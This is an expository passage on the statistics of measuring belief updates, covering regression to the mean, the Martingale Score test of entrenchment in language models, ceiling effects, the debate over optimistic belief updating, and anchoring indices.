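The average update falls by 8.6 points as the prior rises by 80, a slope of −0.11. Stronger evidence makes the slope steeper. With signals that are right 90% of the time, the average update would be about +16 points from the low prior and −16 from the high one, a slope of −0.39. The slope is negative because the evidence corrects a prior that was wrong on average. An experimenter who expected a slope of zero would mistake this correction for overreaction to the evidence.

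*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) makes the same point about estimates of a quantity. Suppose the quantity comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a learner sees one measurement whose noise also has a variance of 1. The best estimate is half of the measured value. If the quantity is 2, the learner's estimates will average only 1. The errors cancel only when averaged over all possible values of the quantity, weighted by the prior.

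Self-generated priors can cause a milder version of this problem if they are poorly calibrated. If people who report 90% are right only 70% of the time, a signal with 75% accuracy will lower a perfect Bayesian's belief from 90% by about 2 points on average. With imposed priors, the experimenter can prevent the problem by ensuring that claims given a 10% prior are true 10% of the time. In Barron's urn experiment, for example, the computer chose each urn with the probability that participants had heard.

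### Telling the three sources apart

Noise, partial adoption and priors that don't match the truth all produce negative slopes, so the sign of the slope can't identify the cause. Each also needs a different remedy:

| Source of the slope | Example | Slope | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in self-generated priors | Reliability of 0.8, no evidence | −0.20 | Ask for the prior several times, estimate its reliability and allow for it |
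| Partial adoption of imposed priors | Adoption weight of 0.3, no evidence | −0.70 | Compare answers with and without evidence for the same imposed prior |
| Imposed priors that don't match the truth | Half of claims true, signals 75% accurate | −0.11 | Make claims true as often as the prior states, or compare each answer with the Bayesian posterior for the signal received |

If each doctor gave their prior five times, averaging the answers would reduce the variance of the noise from 100 to 20 and raise the reliability from 0.8 to 0.95. But the experimenter already knows an imposed prior exactly, so measuring it more carefully would not reduce the slope from partial adoption. Asking for the belief twice with no evidence in between would reveal the slopes from noise and partial adoption, but not the slope from priors that don't match the truth, which appears only once signals arrive.

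### Oldham's method and Blomqvist's correction

Statisticians have proposed several ways to remove the slope that noise creates. *Oldham's method*, from 1962, relates the update to the average of the two reports rather than to the first report. If both reports are equally noisy, the noise in the update is unrelated to the noise in the average. The doctors' slope would then be zero, the correct value.

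However, Chiolero and colleagues note that Oldham's method estimates how the change relates to the midpoint of the two reports, while the researcher wanted to know how it relates to the starting belief. The difference matters when evidence affects people by different amounts. Suppose new evidence moves the doctors' real beliefs by amounts that are unrelated to their priors and have a standard deviation of 10 points. The true slope is zero, but the beliefs are now more spread out, so Oldham's method gives +0.11.

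Oldham's method is therefore unsuitable for testing the martingale property. A Bayesian's updates are uncorrelated with the priors, so any learning makes the posteriors more varied than the priors. The method would produce a positive slope for every perfect Bayesian who learned anything, and a researcher might mistake it for entrenchment.

*Blomqvist's correction*, from 1977, keeps the prior on the horizontal axis and adjusts the slope for the noise:

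corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

Here k is the share of the variance that comes from noise, or 1 minus the reliability. For the doctors, k is 0.2, so the corrected slope is (−0.2 + 0.2)/0.8, which is zero. Chiolero and colleagues tested the formula on simulated body-mass index records for 500 children, and it was right on average when they supplied the correct amount of noise.

The formula works only if the researcher knows k. If the researcher thought the doctors' reliability was 0.9, the corrected slope would be −0.11. If the researcher thought it was 0.7, the slope would be +0.14, and doctors who had not changed their minds would appear entrenched.

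Two reports per person aren't enough to calculate the reports' reliability, however many people take part. Fontanari and Santos show this with data on changes in lizards' heat tolerance and the shortening of birds' telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. When the reliability was unknown, any true slope from about −0.88 to +0.28 fitted the data for 30 lizards equally well. For 111 birds, the range was only slightly narrower, from −0.77 to +0.24.

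#### When a correction makes matters worse

Fontanari and Santos argue that researchers are often better off leaving the slope uncorrected. They mainly criticize a method popular among ecologists, which uses the correlation between the two measurements and so needs no estimate of reliability. This method counts real differences in how individuals respond as noise. When the noise is very large, it also gives a slope near zero, whatever the true slope is.

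Blomqvist's correction gives results that vary widely from sample to sample. In simulations with 100 subjects, the variance of the corrected slope was about twice that of the uncorrected one. With fewer than 50 subjects, the corrected slope was sometimes far from the true value, because the formula's denominator can come close to zero. When the true slope was −0.5, the uncorrected slope had the smallest average squared error in these small samples, despite its bias.

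One recommended approach is to keep the uncorrected slope and compare it with reliability − 1 instead of zero. In one simulated sample of 100 blood-pressure patients, the treatment had the same average effect at every starting blood pressure. The observed slope was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to −0.29. The interval excludes zero, so an ordinary test would have indicated that patients with higher starting blood pressure responded differently. But it includes −0.31, the slope that noise alone would produce.

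The comparison still requires at least a rough estimate of the reliability. Noise could account for the lizards' observed slope of −0.87 if the reliability was below about 0.59. If measurements of their heat tolerance were as reliable as those of human blood pressure, the researchers would have to conclude that the effect was real.

The argument against correcting is weaker for language models. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions and obtain each prior many times in separate calls. The repeated calls let the researcher estimate how reliable the measured priors are, and the large number of questions provides enough data for a stable correction.

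### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues used the slope of the update against the prior to test language models for entrenchment:

update = M × prior + constant

M is the *Martingale Score*. A score of +0.10 means that when one prior is 10 points higher than another, its update is on average 1 point higher. A positive score has been interpreted as entrenchment.

They tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasting questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, questions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and GPT-4o, as judge, assigned a probability to each step.

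With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged +0.103 on ChangeMyView, +0.086 on the conference papers and +0.037 on forecasting. Each score is for one reasoning step, so the effect could build up over many steps. Instructing the models to be critical of their own opinions made little difference. The average score over all questions and both types of reasoning was 0.072 with this instruction and 0.075 with no instruction.

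The three negative scores all came from the conference papers, when the researchers told the models to argue only for their existing belief. Since this instruction should have produced the most entrenchment, the negative scores suggest that the slope also reflects something besides entrenchment. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

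#### What noise does to the score

To see how noise affects the score, suppose the true slope, between a model's real prior and its real update, is β. Each extra point of real prior then raises the posterior by 1 + β points. Only part of any difference between recorded priors is real, and the reliability gives that part. Each extra point of recorded prior therefore raises the posterior by reliability × (1 + β) points. Subtracting the prior to get the update takes 1 from this slope:

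observed slope = reliability × (1 + true slope) − 1

| Reliability | Observed slope if the true slope is 0 | Observed slope if the true slope is +0.10 | Observed slope if the true slope is +0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 0.95 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.04 |

At a reliability of 0.9, a model with a true slope of +0.10 would score −0.01 and appear almost perfectly rational. If the noise in the first and last scores is independent, it can only lower the score of such a model, so the positive scores would understate the entrenchment. At the same reliability, the average of +0.103 on ChangeMyView would correspond to a true slope of about +0.23, and the forecasting average of +0.037 to about +0.15.

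Scores near zero are harder to interpret, because entrenchment and noise may have cancelled each other out. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment, but a judge that scored debates less consistently would also produce lower scores. Noise could also explain the differences between subjects. A true slope of +0.16 for both ChangeMyView and forecasting would reproduce their average scores if reliability was 0.95 for ChangeMyView and about 0.89 for forecasting. Reliability could differ this much even with an equally consistent judge if the models' beliefs varied less on forecasting questions.

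Noise also complicates their evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. They found that forecasts tended to be less accurate when the absolute value of the score was larger. If noise pushed a rational model's score down to −0.05, this analysis would treat it the same as +0.05.

#### Errors that carry over between steps

The formula assumes that the judge makes an independent error in each probability. This is doubtful here, because the judge filled in all the probabilities for a piece of reasoning in one pass, with the whole text in view. If it overrated a claim by 10 points at every step, the error would cancel out of the update and would not produce the usual negative slope.

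If the judge's errors grew from beginning to end, they would produce a positive slope. For example, if they grew by 50%, a claim overrated by 10 points at the beginning would be overrated by 15 at the end. At a reliability of 0.9, this would add 0.05 to the score, more than the forecasting average, even if the model's belief never changed. Such growth is plausible because the instructions asked the judge, as an independent observer, for its own probability after each step. The score may therefore partly measure how the judge's opinion grows stronger as it reads.

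Cautious openings could have a similar effect. Suppose a model's belief stays constant but its first steps express it weakly, so the judge's first score is 10% closer to 50% than it should be. If the last score is correct, the slope will be +0.11.

He and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that their results came from a biased judge. The scores from their judge, GPT-4o, correlated with those of three other models at 0.75 to 0.78, and with those of two people, who scored about 20 problems each, at 0.88 and 0.72. But judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge, and cites earlier work that found them between language models from different companies. Judges could also agree on how high a belief is without agreeing on how much it changed.

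These correlations can't serve as the reliability in the formula either. If the judges' errors were independent of each other and new at every step, a correlation of 0.78 would imply a reliability of 0.78. The forecasting average of +0.037 would then correspond to a true slope of +0.33 per step. If beliefs moved away from a midpoint of 50% at that rate, a belief of 60% would rise above 90% within five steps. More probably, much of the judge's error persisted from step to step.

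A better approach would be to run the same judge on the same reasoning several times. *Rating Roulette* (2025) did this for other tasks and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On a benchmark of conversations, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1, well below the usual standard of 0.8. The judges were more consistent on some other tasks, so these figures can't replace a measurement of judge noise for the Martingale Score, but they show that the noise can be large.

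He and colleagues don't discuss measurement noise or regression to the mean. Their proof that a Bayesian's expected score is zero treats the recorded priors as exact.

#### A correction for the score

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, identify this bias and propose a correction. Like Barron, they use an instrumental variable, in this case the belief recorded one step before the prior:

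corrected score = cov(update, earlier belief) / cov(prior, earlier belief)

The earlier belief is related to the prior, but its noise does not appear in the update. The method was tested on a simulated, perfectly rational agent with noise added to its reported beliefs. The ordinary score was −0.035, close to the −0.040 that the noise formula predicted. The corrected score was +0.002, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

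They then applied the correction to five language models that chose chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results and chose again. The corrected scores were negative at every step, which they interpret as overreaction to new data. This result doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues, whose models reasoned without receiving new data from outside.

The correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. This is more plausible in Akke and colleagues' study, where the judge read each step's reasoning separately, than it would be if the judge had scored every step in one pass. If half of each error carried over to the next step, roughly half of the spurious negative slope would remain.

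The correction also can't remove the slope caused by priors that don't match the truth. The simulation drew the right answer at random from the agent's prior, but each real dataset had fixed results, so a model with confident but mistaken ideas about chemistry could have a negative score even if it updated perfectly. Mistaken priors are probably not the whole explanation, because in one condition the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as types of car and tree, and shuffled them between runs. The models could no longer rely on what they knew about chemistry, but their scores were still negative.

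## Floors, ceilings and the dispute over optimistic updating

Even a perfectly measured belief can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%. In the ventilator example, the same test result raised a prior of 50% by 25 points but a prior of 90% by only 6.4. A researcher who compares these updates in percentage points might wrongly conclude that confident people resist evidence. Psychologists call these distortions *ceiling effects* at the top of a scale and *floor effects* at the bottom.

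The ends of the scale also make responses to equally strong evidence look unequal. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 80%. A worrying test result that triples the odds raises the estimate to 92.3%, a gain of 12.3 percentage points. A reassuring result that divides the odds by three lowers it to 57.1%, a loss of 22.9 points. The doctor gave both results the same weight but seems to respond almost twice as strongly to good news. With a prior of 20%, the same doctor would seem to respond almost twice as strongly to bad news.

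Noise becomes one-sided near the ends of the scale. Suppose many doctors all believe that a risk is 97%, and their reports contain noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Nobody can report more than 100%, so anyone whose noise would carry them past it says 100%. The reports then average 94.3%. About 38% of the doctors say 100% at first. If the researcher asks those doctors again without giving any evidence, their answers will average 94.3%, an apparent loss of confidence of 5.7 points. The limit also makes real changes look smaller. If every doctor's belief rose from 97% to 99%, the average report would rise by only about 1.2 points.

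### Repairing the scale

A common correction is to divide each update by its *headroom*, the distance from the prior to the end of the scale in the direction of the update. A prior of 80% has 20 points of headroom above it and 80 below. Dividing by headroom treats a rise from 80% to 90% as equivalent to a fall from 80% to 40%, since each covers half the available distance.

This would be the right correction for someone who always moves a fixed share of the way to the end of the scale. Bayes' rule doesn't work like that. If evidence multiplies the odds by L, the share of the upward headroom that a Bayesian uses is:

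p(L − 1) / (1 + p(L − 1))

This share grows with the prior, p. For evidence that divides the odds by L, the formula is the same with 1 − p in place of p. The table shows the results for a likelihood ratio of 3 in each direction.

| Prior | Update, evidence in favour | Update, evidence against | Share of headroom, in favour | Share of headroom, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +22.9 | −12.3 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
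| 50% | +25.0 | −25.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | +12.3 | −22.9 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

At 80%, the doctor appears to favour good news in the raw updates and to favour bad news even more strongly in the corrected ones, so the correction replaces one artifact with its opposite. It also magnifies noise near the ends of the scale, because a one-point rise from 98% counts as half of the possible increase.

Log-odds solve this problem for a Bayesian, but they are infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers therefore have to replace those answers with less extreme ones, and the measured update depends heavily on the replacement. If a subject moves from 90% to 100%, replacing the 100% with 99% gives an update of 2.40 in log-odds, while replacing it with 99.9% gives 4.71. Log-odds also magnify small inaccuracies near the ends of the scale. The step from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large in log-odds as the step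 from 50% to 51%, although either might just reflect rounding.

A researcher could instead drop the extreme answers, but this can create an average update where none existed. Suppose a subject with an accurate prior of 90% sees the result of a test that is right 75% of the time. A positive result, which occurs 70% of the time, raises the subject's belief to 96.4%, and a negative result lowers it to 75%. The average posterior is 90%, as the martingale property requires. If the researcher drops every answer above 95%, only the negative results remain, and the average update becomes −15 points. Dropping extreme priors avoids this problem but leaves a sample of less certain subjects, who may use evidence differently from the others.

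### Keeping a model's answers away from the ends

Avoiding extreme answers in the first place would be better, and Jhang tested whether a different question could do this. The models read a short description of a scene and judged how likely a statement about it was. They then judged the statement again after reading one more sentence, which human annotators had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

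Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one number reduced the share of extreme answers in all fifteen set-ups. Jhang counted an answer as extreme if it was at most 5% or at least 95%. In a smaller test on two OpenAI models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before a single estimate also reduced the share of extreme answers, from 13% to 9% in one model and from 18% to 11% in the other.

Jhang measured sensitivity to evidence as the average movement in the expected direction over one strengthening and one weakening sentence. The prior cancels out of this average:

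[(posterior after strengthening − prior) + (prior − posterior after weakening)] / 2 = (posterior after strengthening − posterior after weakening) / 2

Noise in the recorded prior therefore can't affect the result, but the ends of the scale can, because both posteriors depend on the starting belief. With likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, a Bayesian who starts at 50% would score 25 points, and one who starts at 90% would score 10.7.

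When models gave a single estimate, they moved by 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. Using the weighted average of five estimates instead changed that movement by between −13.7 and +0.5 points, so in most set-ups the models seemed less sensitive to the evidence. Averaging probably caused some of this loss. If a model's best estimate is 98%, most of the alternatives it can list are lower, so the average falls towards the middle of the scale. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the model's most heavily weighted estimate moved further than the weighted average, which moved further than a plain average of the five. For Google's Gemma 31B, the weighted average moved 2.9 points less than the single estimate, the plain average 7.0 points less, and the most heavily weighted estimate 0.6 points more.

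The annotators labelled only the direction of each sentence's effect, so nobody knows how far a model should have moved or whether the smaller movements were worse. Some of the single estimates may have moved too far.

### Worsening and improving patients

Zeng and Zhang used the headroom correction to test whether a model responds more to bad news about a patient than to good news. They took 4,545 cases in which Qwen3-8B had already estimated a patient's risk of needing a ventilator. They kept that estimate fixed and added new respiratory measurements, at three strengths, that showed the patient getting worse or better.

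| Strength of evidence | Update if worsening | Update if improving | Difference in size | Difference after dividing by headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 | −11.7 | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | 12.1 | +0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | 19.7 | +0.158 |

Measured in points, the model always responded more to worsening than to improvement. After the correction for unequal headroom, it seemed to respond slightly more to improvement when the evidence was weak, but it still responded more to worsening when the evidence was moderate or strong. Zeng and Zhang conclude that unequal headroom contributed to the raw difference under weak evidence but doesn't explain the difference under moderate and strong evidence.

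The change of sign under subtle evidence may come from the correction itself. If every prior had been 39%, which would reproduce the corrected difference of −0.030, the model's log-odds would have risen by 0.67 after worsening evidence and fallen by 0.53 after improving evidence, so it would still have given more weight to worsening evidence. A perfect Bayesian who started at 39% and saw evidence that doubled or halved the odds would have a corrected difference of −0.10, so the model's −0.030 is not evidence that it favoured good news. The real priors varied, so this is only a rough illustration of how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

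Zeng and Zhang also divided the strong-evidence cases into four groups by prior risk. From the lowest-risk group to the highest, the corrected differences were +0.324, +0.046, +0.036 and +0.067. They take the positive values in every group as evidence against a floor or ceiling effect. However, a Bayesian would also have a positive corrected difference for any prior above 50%. With a prior of 80% and evidence that multiplies or divides the odds by 10, the difference would be +0.24. A small positive value among high-risk patients could therefore occur despite a preference for good news.

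The low-risk group provides much better evidence, because the correction should push its difference below zero. A Bayesian who started at 10% and saw the same evidence would have a difference of −0.42. Even one who never reported less than 5% would have a difference of −0.03, so reluctance to give very low numbers can't easily account for +0.324 on its own.

Zeng and Zhang matched the worsening and improving measurements in strength, but the two kinds of measurement may still not have been equally informative about ventilation. A patient whose blood oxygen is already 97% can deteriorate a great deal but can hardly improve, so a sharp fall should probably change a doctor's mind more than a small rise. Without the correct likelihood ratios, we can't tell whether the model updated too much on bad news or was right to update more because that news was more informative.

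### The belief update task

Psychologists have argued for a decade about the same kind of comparison in people. In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced the *belief update task*, in which participants estimate their chance of experiencing each of 80 unpleasant events, such as robbery or card fraud. After each estimate, they see how common the event is among people like them. In a second session, they estimate all their risks again. The researchers count a rate below the participant's first estimate as good news and a rate above it as bad news.

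People usually move further towards the stated rate after good news than after bad news. Many researchers conclude that people accept information more readily when they like it, which would explain how they stay optimistic despite being told the facts. Sharot and Garrett (2022), in *A guideline and cautionary Note*, add that the effect is absent in people with depression.

In this task, the room to move is mainly the distance between the first estimate and the stated rate, which researchers call the *estimation error*. Sharot and Garrett give an example with leukaemia. One participant estimates a 50% risk, learns that the rate is 20%, and changes the estimate to 28%. Another estimates 10%, learns the same rate, and changes the estimate to 18%. The good news moves the estimate by 22 points and the bad news by only 8. But the first participant covers 73% of the distance to the stated rate and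 the second covers 80%, so the bad news has slightly more effect relative to the estimation error.

Such differences don't average out if most of the events are rare. Suppose the true rate is always 30% and people's first estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Those who guess too high are wrong by 35 points on average, and those who guess too low by 15. If everyone then moves halfway to the true rate, the average update is 17.5 points after good news and 7.5 after bad news. With a true rate of 50%, both averages would be 12.5 points.

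### Unbiased agents that look optimistic

In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the whole pattern of optimistic updating was a statistical artifact. Harris and Hahn, both on that team, had already criticised an older method that asked people to compare their own risk with the average person's. As *Unrealistic comparative optimism* explains, their analysis showed that perfectly rational people can look optimistic when events are rare.

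If an event will happen to 5 people in 100, and all 100 know whether it will happen to them, the 95 it will miss are slightly below the average risk of 5% and the other 5 are far above it. The true differences from the average therefore average zero. When people rate their own risk against the average on a scale from −3 to +3, however, the 95 might answer −1, and the other 5 can't go higher than +3. The average answer is then −0.8, as if people believed they were safer than they are.

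For the newer task, Shah and colleagues compared people with a Bayesian who combines the population rate with personal knowledge. A careful driver, for example, might have good reason to expect fewer accidents than average. The participant's own estimates show how much difference this knowledge makes:

likelihood ratio = odds of own risk / odds of the guessed population rate

correct new odds = odds of the actual population rate × likelihood ratio

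By this standard, the task can misclassify good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, illustrate the problem with a participant who estimates their own risk of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%. The participant then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, because robbery is less common than the participant thought, but the task counts it as bad news because 30% is higher than the participant's own 10%. By the formula, the likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the participant should lower their own estimate from 10% to 6.7%. The task would record this as a move in the wrong direction after bad news. A few such cases could make a group of rational people appear to ignore bad news.

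The curvature of the probability scale can create an asymmetry even when every case is in the right category. For example, two people might each have personal knowledge that halves their odds (a likelihood ratio of 0.5), when the true population rate is 30%.

| Guessed population rate | Own risk before | Own risk after | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (good news) | 25.0% | 17.6% | 7.4 |
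| 20% (bad news) | 11.1% | 17.6% | 6.5 |

Both people misjudged the rate by 10 points and updated perfectly, but good news had the larger effect. With a likelihood ratio of 2, bad news would have the larger effect, at 12.8 points compared with 11.0 for good news.

Shah and colleagues simulated 52 unbiased Bayesian agents with a population rate of 30%, and these agents also appeared optimistic. They then ran five experiments with people, analysed the results with several methods, and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Some of the experiments included pleasant events, such as receiving a present, and people appeared pessimistic about these. This is the expected result if the task itself causes larger downward updates, because a lower chance of a pleasant event is bad news.

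### The reply from the task's defenders

Garrett and Sharot answered each part of this argument. They pointed to two earlier studies in which participants had also guessed the population rate, which let the researchers classify the news correctly. The optimistic pattern remained in both studies.

They also objected that the simulated agents were unrealistic. In the simulation, 93% of the likelihood ratios were below 1 and the average was 0.70. Among 32 real participants from an earlier study, the average was 1.12, not significantly different from 1. With likelihood ratios near 1, unbiased agents would show no asymmetry.

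The average likelihood ratio is a poor guide, however. Someone who halves the odds for one event and doubles them for another has an average ratio of 1.25, although the two effects cancel out. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found an average of about 1.55, yet 56% of the individual ratios were below 1. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that a person's average ratio can be 1 or more even if their estimates are lower on average for themselves than for others, and say that this was true of their own data. The best test is to calculate the Bayesian update for each real answer. When Garrett and Sharot did this, they found that participants' updates were further from the Bayesian standard after bad news than after good news.

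Garrett and Sharot used their own simulation to explain the pessimism about pleasant events. Each simulated participant made a random first estimate, saw a population rate, and moved to a random point between the two. Most of the rates that Shah and colleagues had used in two experiments were below 50%. With those rates, the difference in updating between good and bad news was significant in all 1,000 simulated experiments, and the participants looked optimistic about unpleasant events and pessimistic about pleasant ones. With rates centred on 50%, the difference was significant in only 5% of the simulated experiments, about what chance would produce.

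This simulation explains the reversal, but it also supports part of the case against the task, because it shows that participants with no preference for good news can look optimistic about unpleasant events simply because most of the events are rare. The original version of the task partly avoids this problem because its ranges were both centred on 40%. Participants could answer only between 3% and 77%, and the population rates lay between 10% and 70%.

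Shah and colleagues invented the population rates in their other three experiments. In *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, Marks and Baines (2017) explain that Shah and colleagues created these rates by raising or lowering each participant's first estimate by 17% to 40% of its value. High estimates therefore led to larger errors than low ones. Across all five experiments, the average error for pleasant events was 13.6 points when the news was bad and 7.3 when it was good. Marks and Baines repeated the design with half of the events and made the errors more even in size. They reported optimistic updating.

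### Experiments with more balanced errors

Garrett and Sharot also ran a new experiment about everyday events in the coming month, such as having an argument with a relative. To get the population rates, they asked 227 people which of these events had happened to them in the past four weeks, and they chose events whose rates centred on 50%. The 142 participants in the main experiment could answer between 5% and 95%.

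For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For pleasant events, the averages were 8.7 and 7.8 points. Both differences were significant after controlling for the size of the estimation error and how well participants remembered the rates. The rarity of the events can't explain this result. But the adjustment for estimation error assumes that updates grow in proportion to the error, and a Bayesian's updates don't quite do so when the likelihood ratio differs from 1.

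Kuzmanovic and Rigoux dealt with this by comparing each update with the Bayesian one. Their 27 participants guessed the population rate as well as their own risk, and both numbers stayed on the screen so that participants didn't have to remember them. The researchers secretly invented the population rates to make the errors about the same size, at 13.5 points for good news and 13.9 for bad. They also assigned events to good or bad news at random, so noise in people's guesses didn't determine which kind of news they received.

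| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Average update | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Average Bayesian update | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Shortfall | 3.5 | 5.5 |

A Bayesian with the same starting estimates would have moved slightly further after bad news, but the participants moved further after good news. General conservatism can't explain much of this difference. Overall, the participants' updates were about 61% as large as a Bayesian's. If that ratio had been the same for both kinds of news, the shortfall would have been about 0.4 points larger after bad news than after good news, instead of 2.0.

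This is probably the strongest result in favour of optimistic updating, though it comes from a small sample. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also point out that one of Shah and colleagues' own experiments showed the same kind of difference. There, participants fell short of the Bayesian update by 1.7 points after good news and 7.6 after bad news. In another experiment, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

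*A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* (2022) again found widespread conservatism, but this time more participants were pessimistic than optimistic, and a sizeable fraction updated more or less rationally. Comparing updates with Bayes' rule evidently doesn't settle the dispute over optimistic updating by itself.

### Events that nobody minds

If optimism causes the asymmetry, it should disappear when people don't care whether the event happens. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested this with neutral events. In three experiments with 300 participants in total, they still found an asymmetry, which a desire for good news couldn't explain. The results also varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

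In *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, Garrett and Sharot (2023) objected that Burton and colleagues had used a 0% to 100% scale with population rates averaging about 30%. As in the simulations, this combination would produce larger downward updates without any bias. They also objected that the main statistical model didn't allow the asymmetry to vary from person to person, so it could make a chance difference look significant.

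The pooled results in the original paper left out a fourth experiment with 200 participants. When Garrett and Sharot added it, one of four alternative analyses showed a significant asymmetry (p = 0.001) and the other three narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07). Those three results are weak evidence for an asymmetry, but they don't show that there was none.

Garrett and Sharot then ran their own experiment, asking 100 people about 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, using the original 3% to 77% scale. They analysed only the events each participant had rated neutral. Participants changed their estimates by about the same amount whether the event turned out to be more or less likely than they had thought (p = 0.74). A regression of updates on estimation errors also showed no difference.

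The other three analyses did find differences. Participants made 46% of the Bayesian update when the event was less likely than they had thought, and 67% when it was more likely. Learning rates calculated for each answer gave 0.58 and 0.80, respectively, and the shortfalls from the Bayesian update were 8 and 4 points. By all three measures, participants responded less strongly when they learned that an event was less likely, since a larger shortfall also means a weaker response. Garrett and Sharot, however, describe the first two results as the opposite of Burton and colleagues' finding and the third as being in the same direction.

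The experiment therefore partly supports both sides. With a balanced scale, the simple asymmetry that Burton and colleagues reported disappeared. However, the Bayesian measures still showed an asymmetry for events that people considered neutral, so a significant result on such a measure doesn't establish that people's wishes influenced them. Here the measures suggested weaker responses to lower risks. If they have the same tendency for unpleasant events, they would hide optimism there rather than create it.

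The experiment also suggests that news often ends up in the wrong category. Garrett and Sharot argued in 2017 that this affected only a few answers, but in the 2023 data, comparing the stated rate with the participant's guess about the population would have changed the category of 25% of the answers about neutral events. Leaving these answers out did not change the main result.

### What each side accepts

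Sharot and Garrett accept that a badly chosen scale can create an apparent bias where none exists. In their guide, they advise researchers to choose events whose population rates centre on the middle of the scale and always to allow for estimation errors. Even with balanced events, they write, participants may tend to give low or high first estimates, leaving them more room to move in one direction. They regard these as mistakes in how some researchers have used the task and continue to defend the original finding.

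Shah and colleagues accept that some groups may be unusually optimistic. Marks and Baines give smokers and gamblers as examples. Shah and colleagues also admit that every available method of analysis, including those they used, has important weaknesses, and that nobody has yet devised a robust test of optimistic updating. An experiment that finds no optimism with these methods is therefore not strong evidence that people are unbiased.

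The two sides still disagree about whether an asymmetry remains once researchers control for the artifacts, and whether people's wishes cause it. Later research has often assumed that the effect is real. For example, *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* simulates agents that learn more from good news, to reproduce the human results. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that the asymmetry was smaller during the pandemic because people responded less to good news. A fixed artifact of the scale wouldn't produce this change by itself, but it might if the pandemic also changed people's first estimates, and so how far they could revise them.

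A cleaner test keeps the prior and the evidence the same and changes only what people hope is true. Barron did this in the urn experiment described earlier. Some participants had an equal stake in both urns, while others would get a larger bonus if the computer had chosen a particular urn. The same ball was good news for some people and neutral for others, although both groups were given the same prior and had the same headroom. Barron found no general tendency to give good news more weight. But a cash bonus matters much less than a serious illness, so people may still treat news about their health differently.

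## Anchoring on numbers supplied and numbers produced

A number can shift people's estimates even if they have no reason to believe it and, unlike with an assigned prior, nobody has asked them to take it seriously. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked for an exact estimate. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) reports that the median estimate was 25% among people who had seen a 10 and 45% among people who had seen a 65.

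The number on the wheel was an *anchor*, a number that people consider before making an estimate and that shifts their estimate towards it. Many later experiments have used the same two steps, a comparison followed by an estimate.

### The anchoring index

The *anchoring index* measures the strength of the pull:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

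For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

This index is the same quantity as the adoption weight, w. With only two imposed priors, w is calculated with the formula above, but usually from averages instead of medians. Zeng and Zhang's supplied risk estimates of 10% and 90% give an index of 26/80, or about 0.33. Anchors also produce the same artifact in the change score. If an experimenter treated the numbers on the wheel as priors, the people who saw 10 would have "updated" by +15 points and those who saw 65 by −20. The slope of the change against the number shown is −0.64, which is −(1 − w) with w = 0.36.

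Tversky and Kahneman didn't tell participants to believe the number on the wheel, so a w of 0.36 doesn't show that participants even partly accepted an assigned prior. They may have rejected the number and still given an answer closer to it than they otherwise would have.

The index also depends on the choice of anchors. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, cite a finding that raising an already unrealistic anchor adds less to the bias than raising a realistic one by the same amount. Unrealistic anchors can therefore have a large effect on estimates but produce a low index. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, dealt with this by asking a separate group for estimates without an anchor, then setting the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, which made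 different questions comparable.

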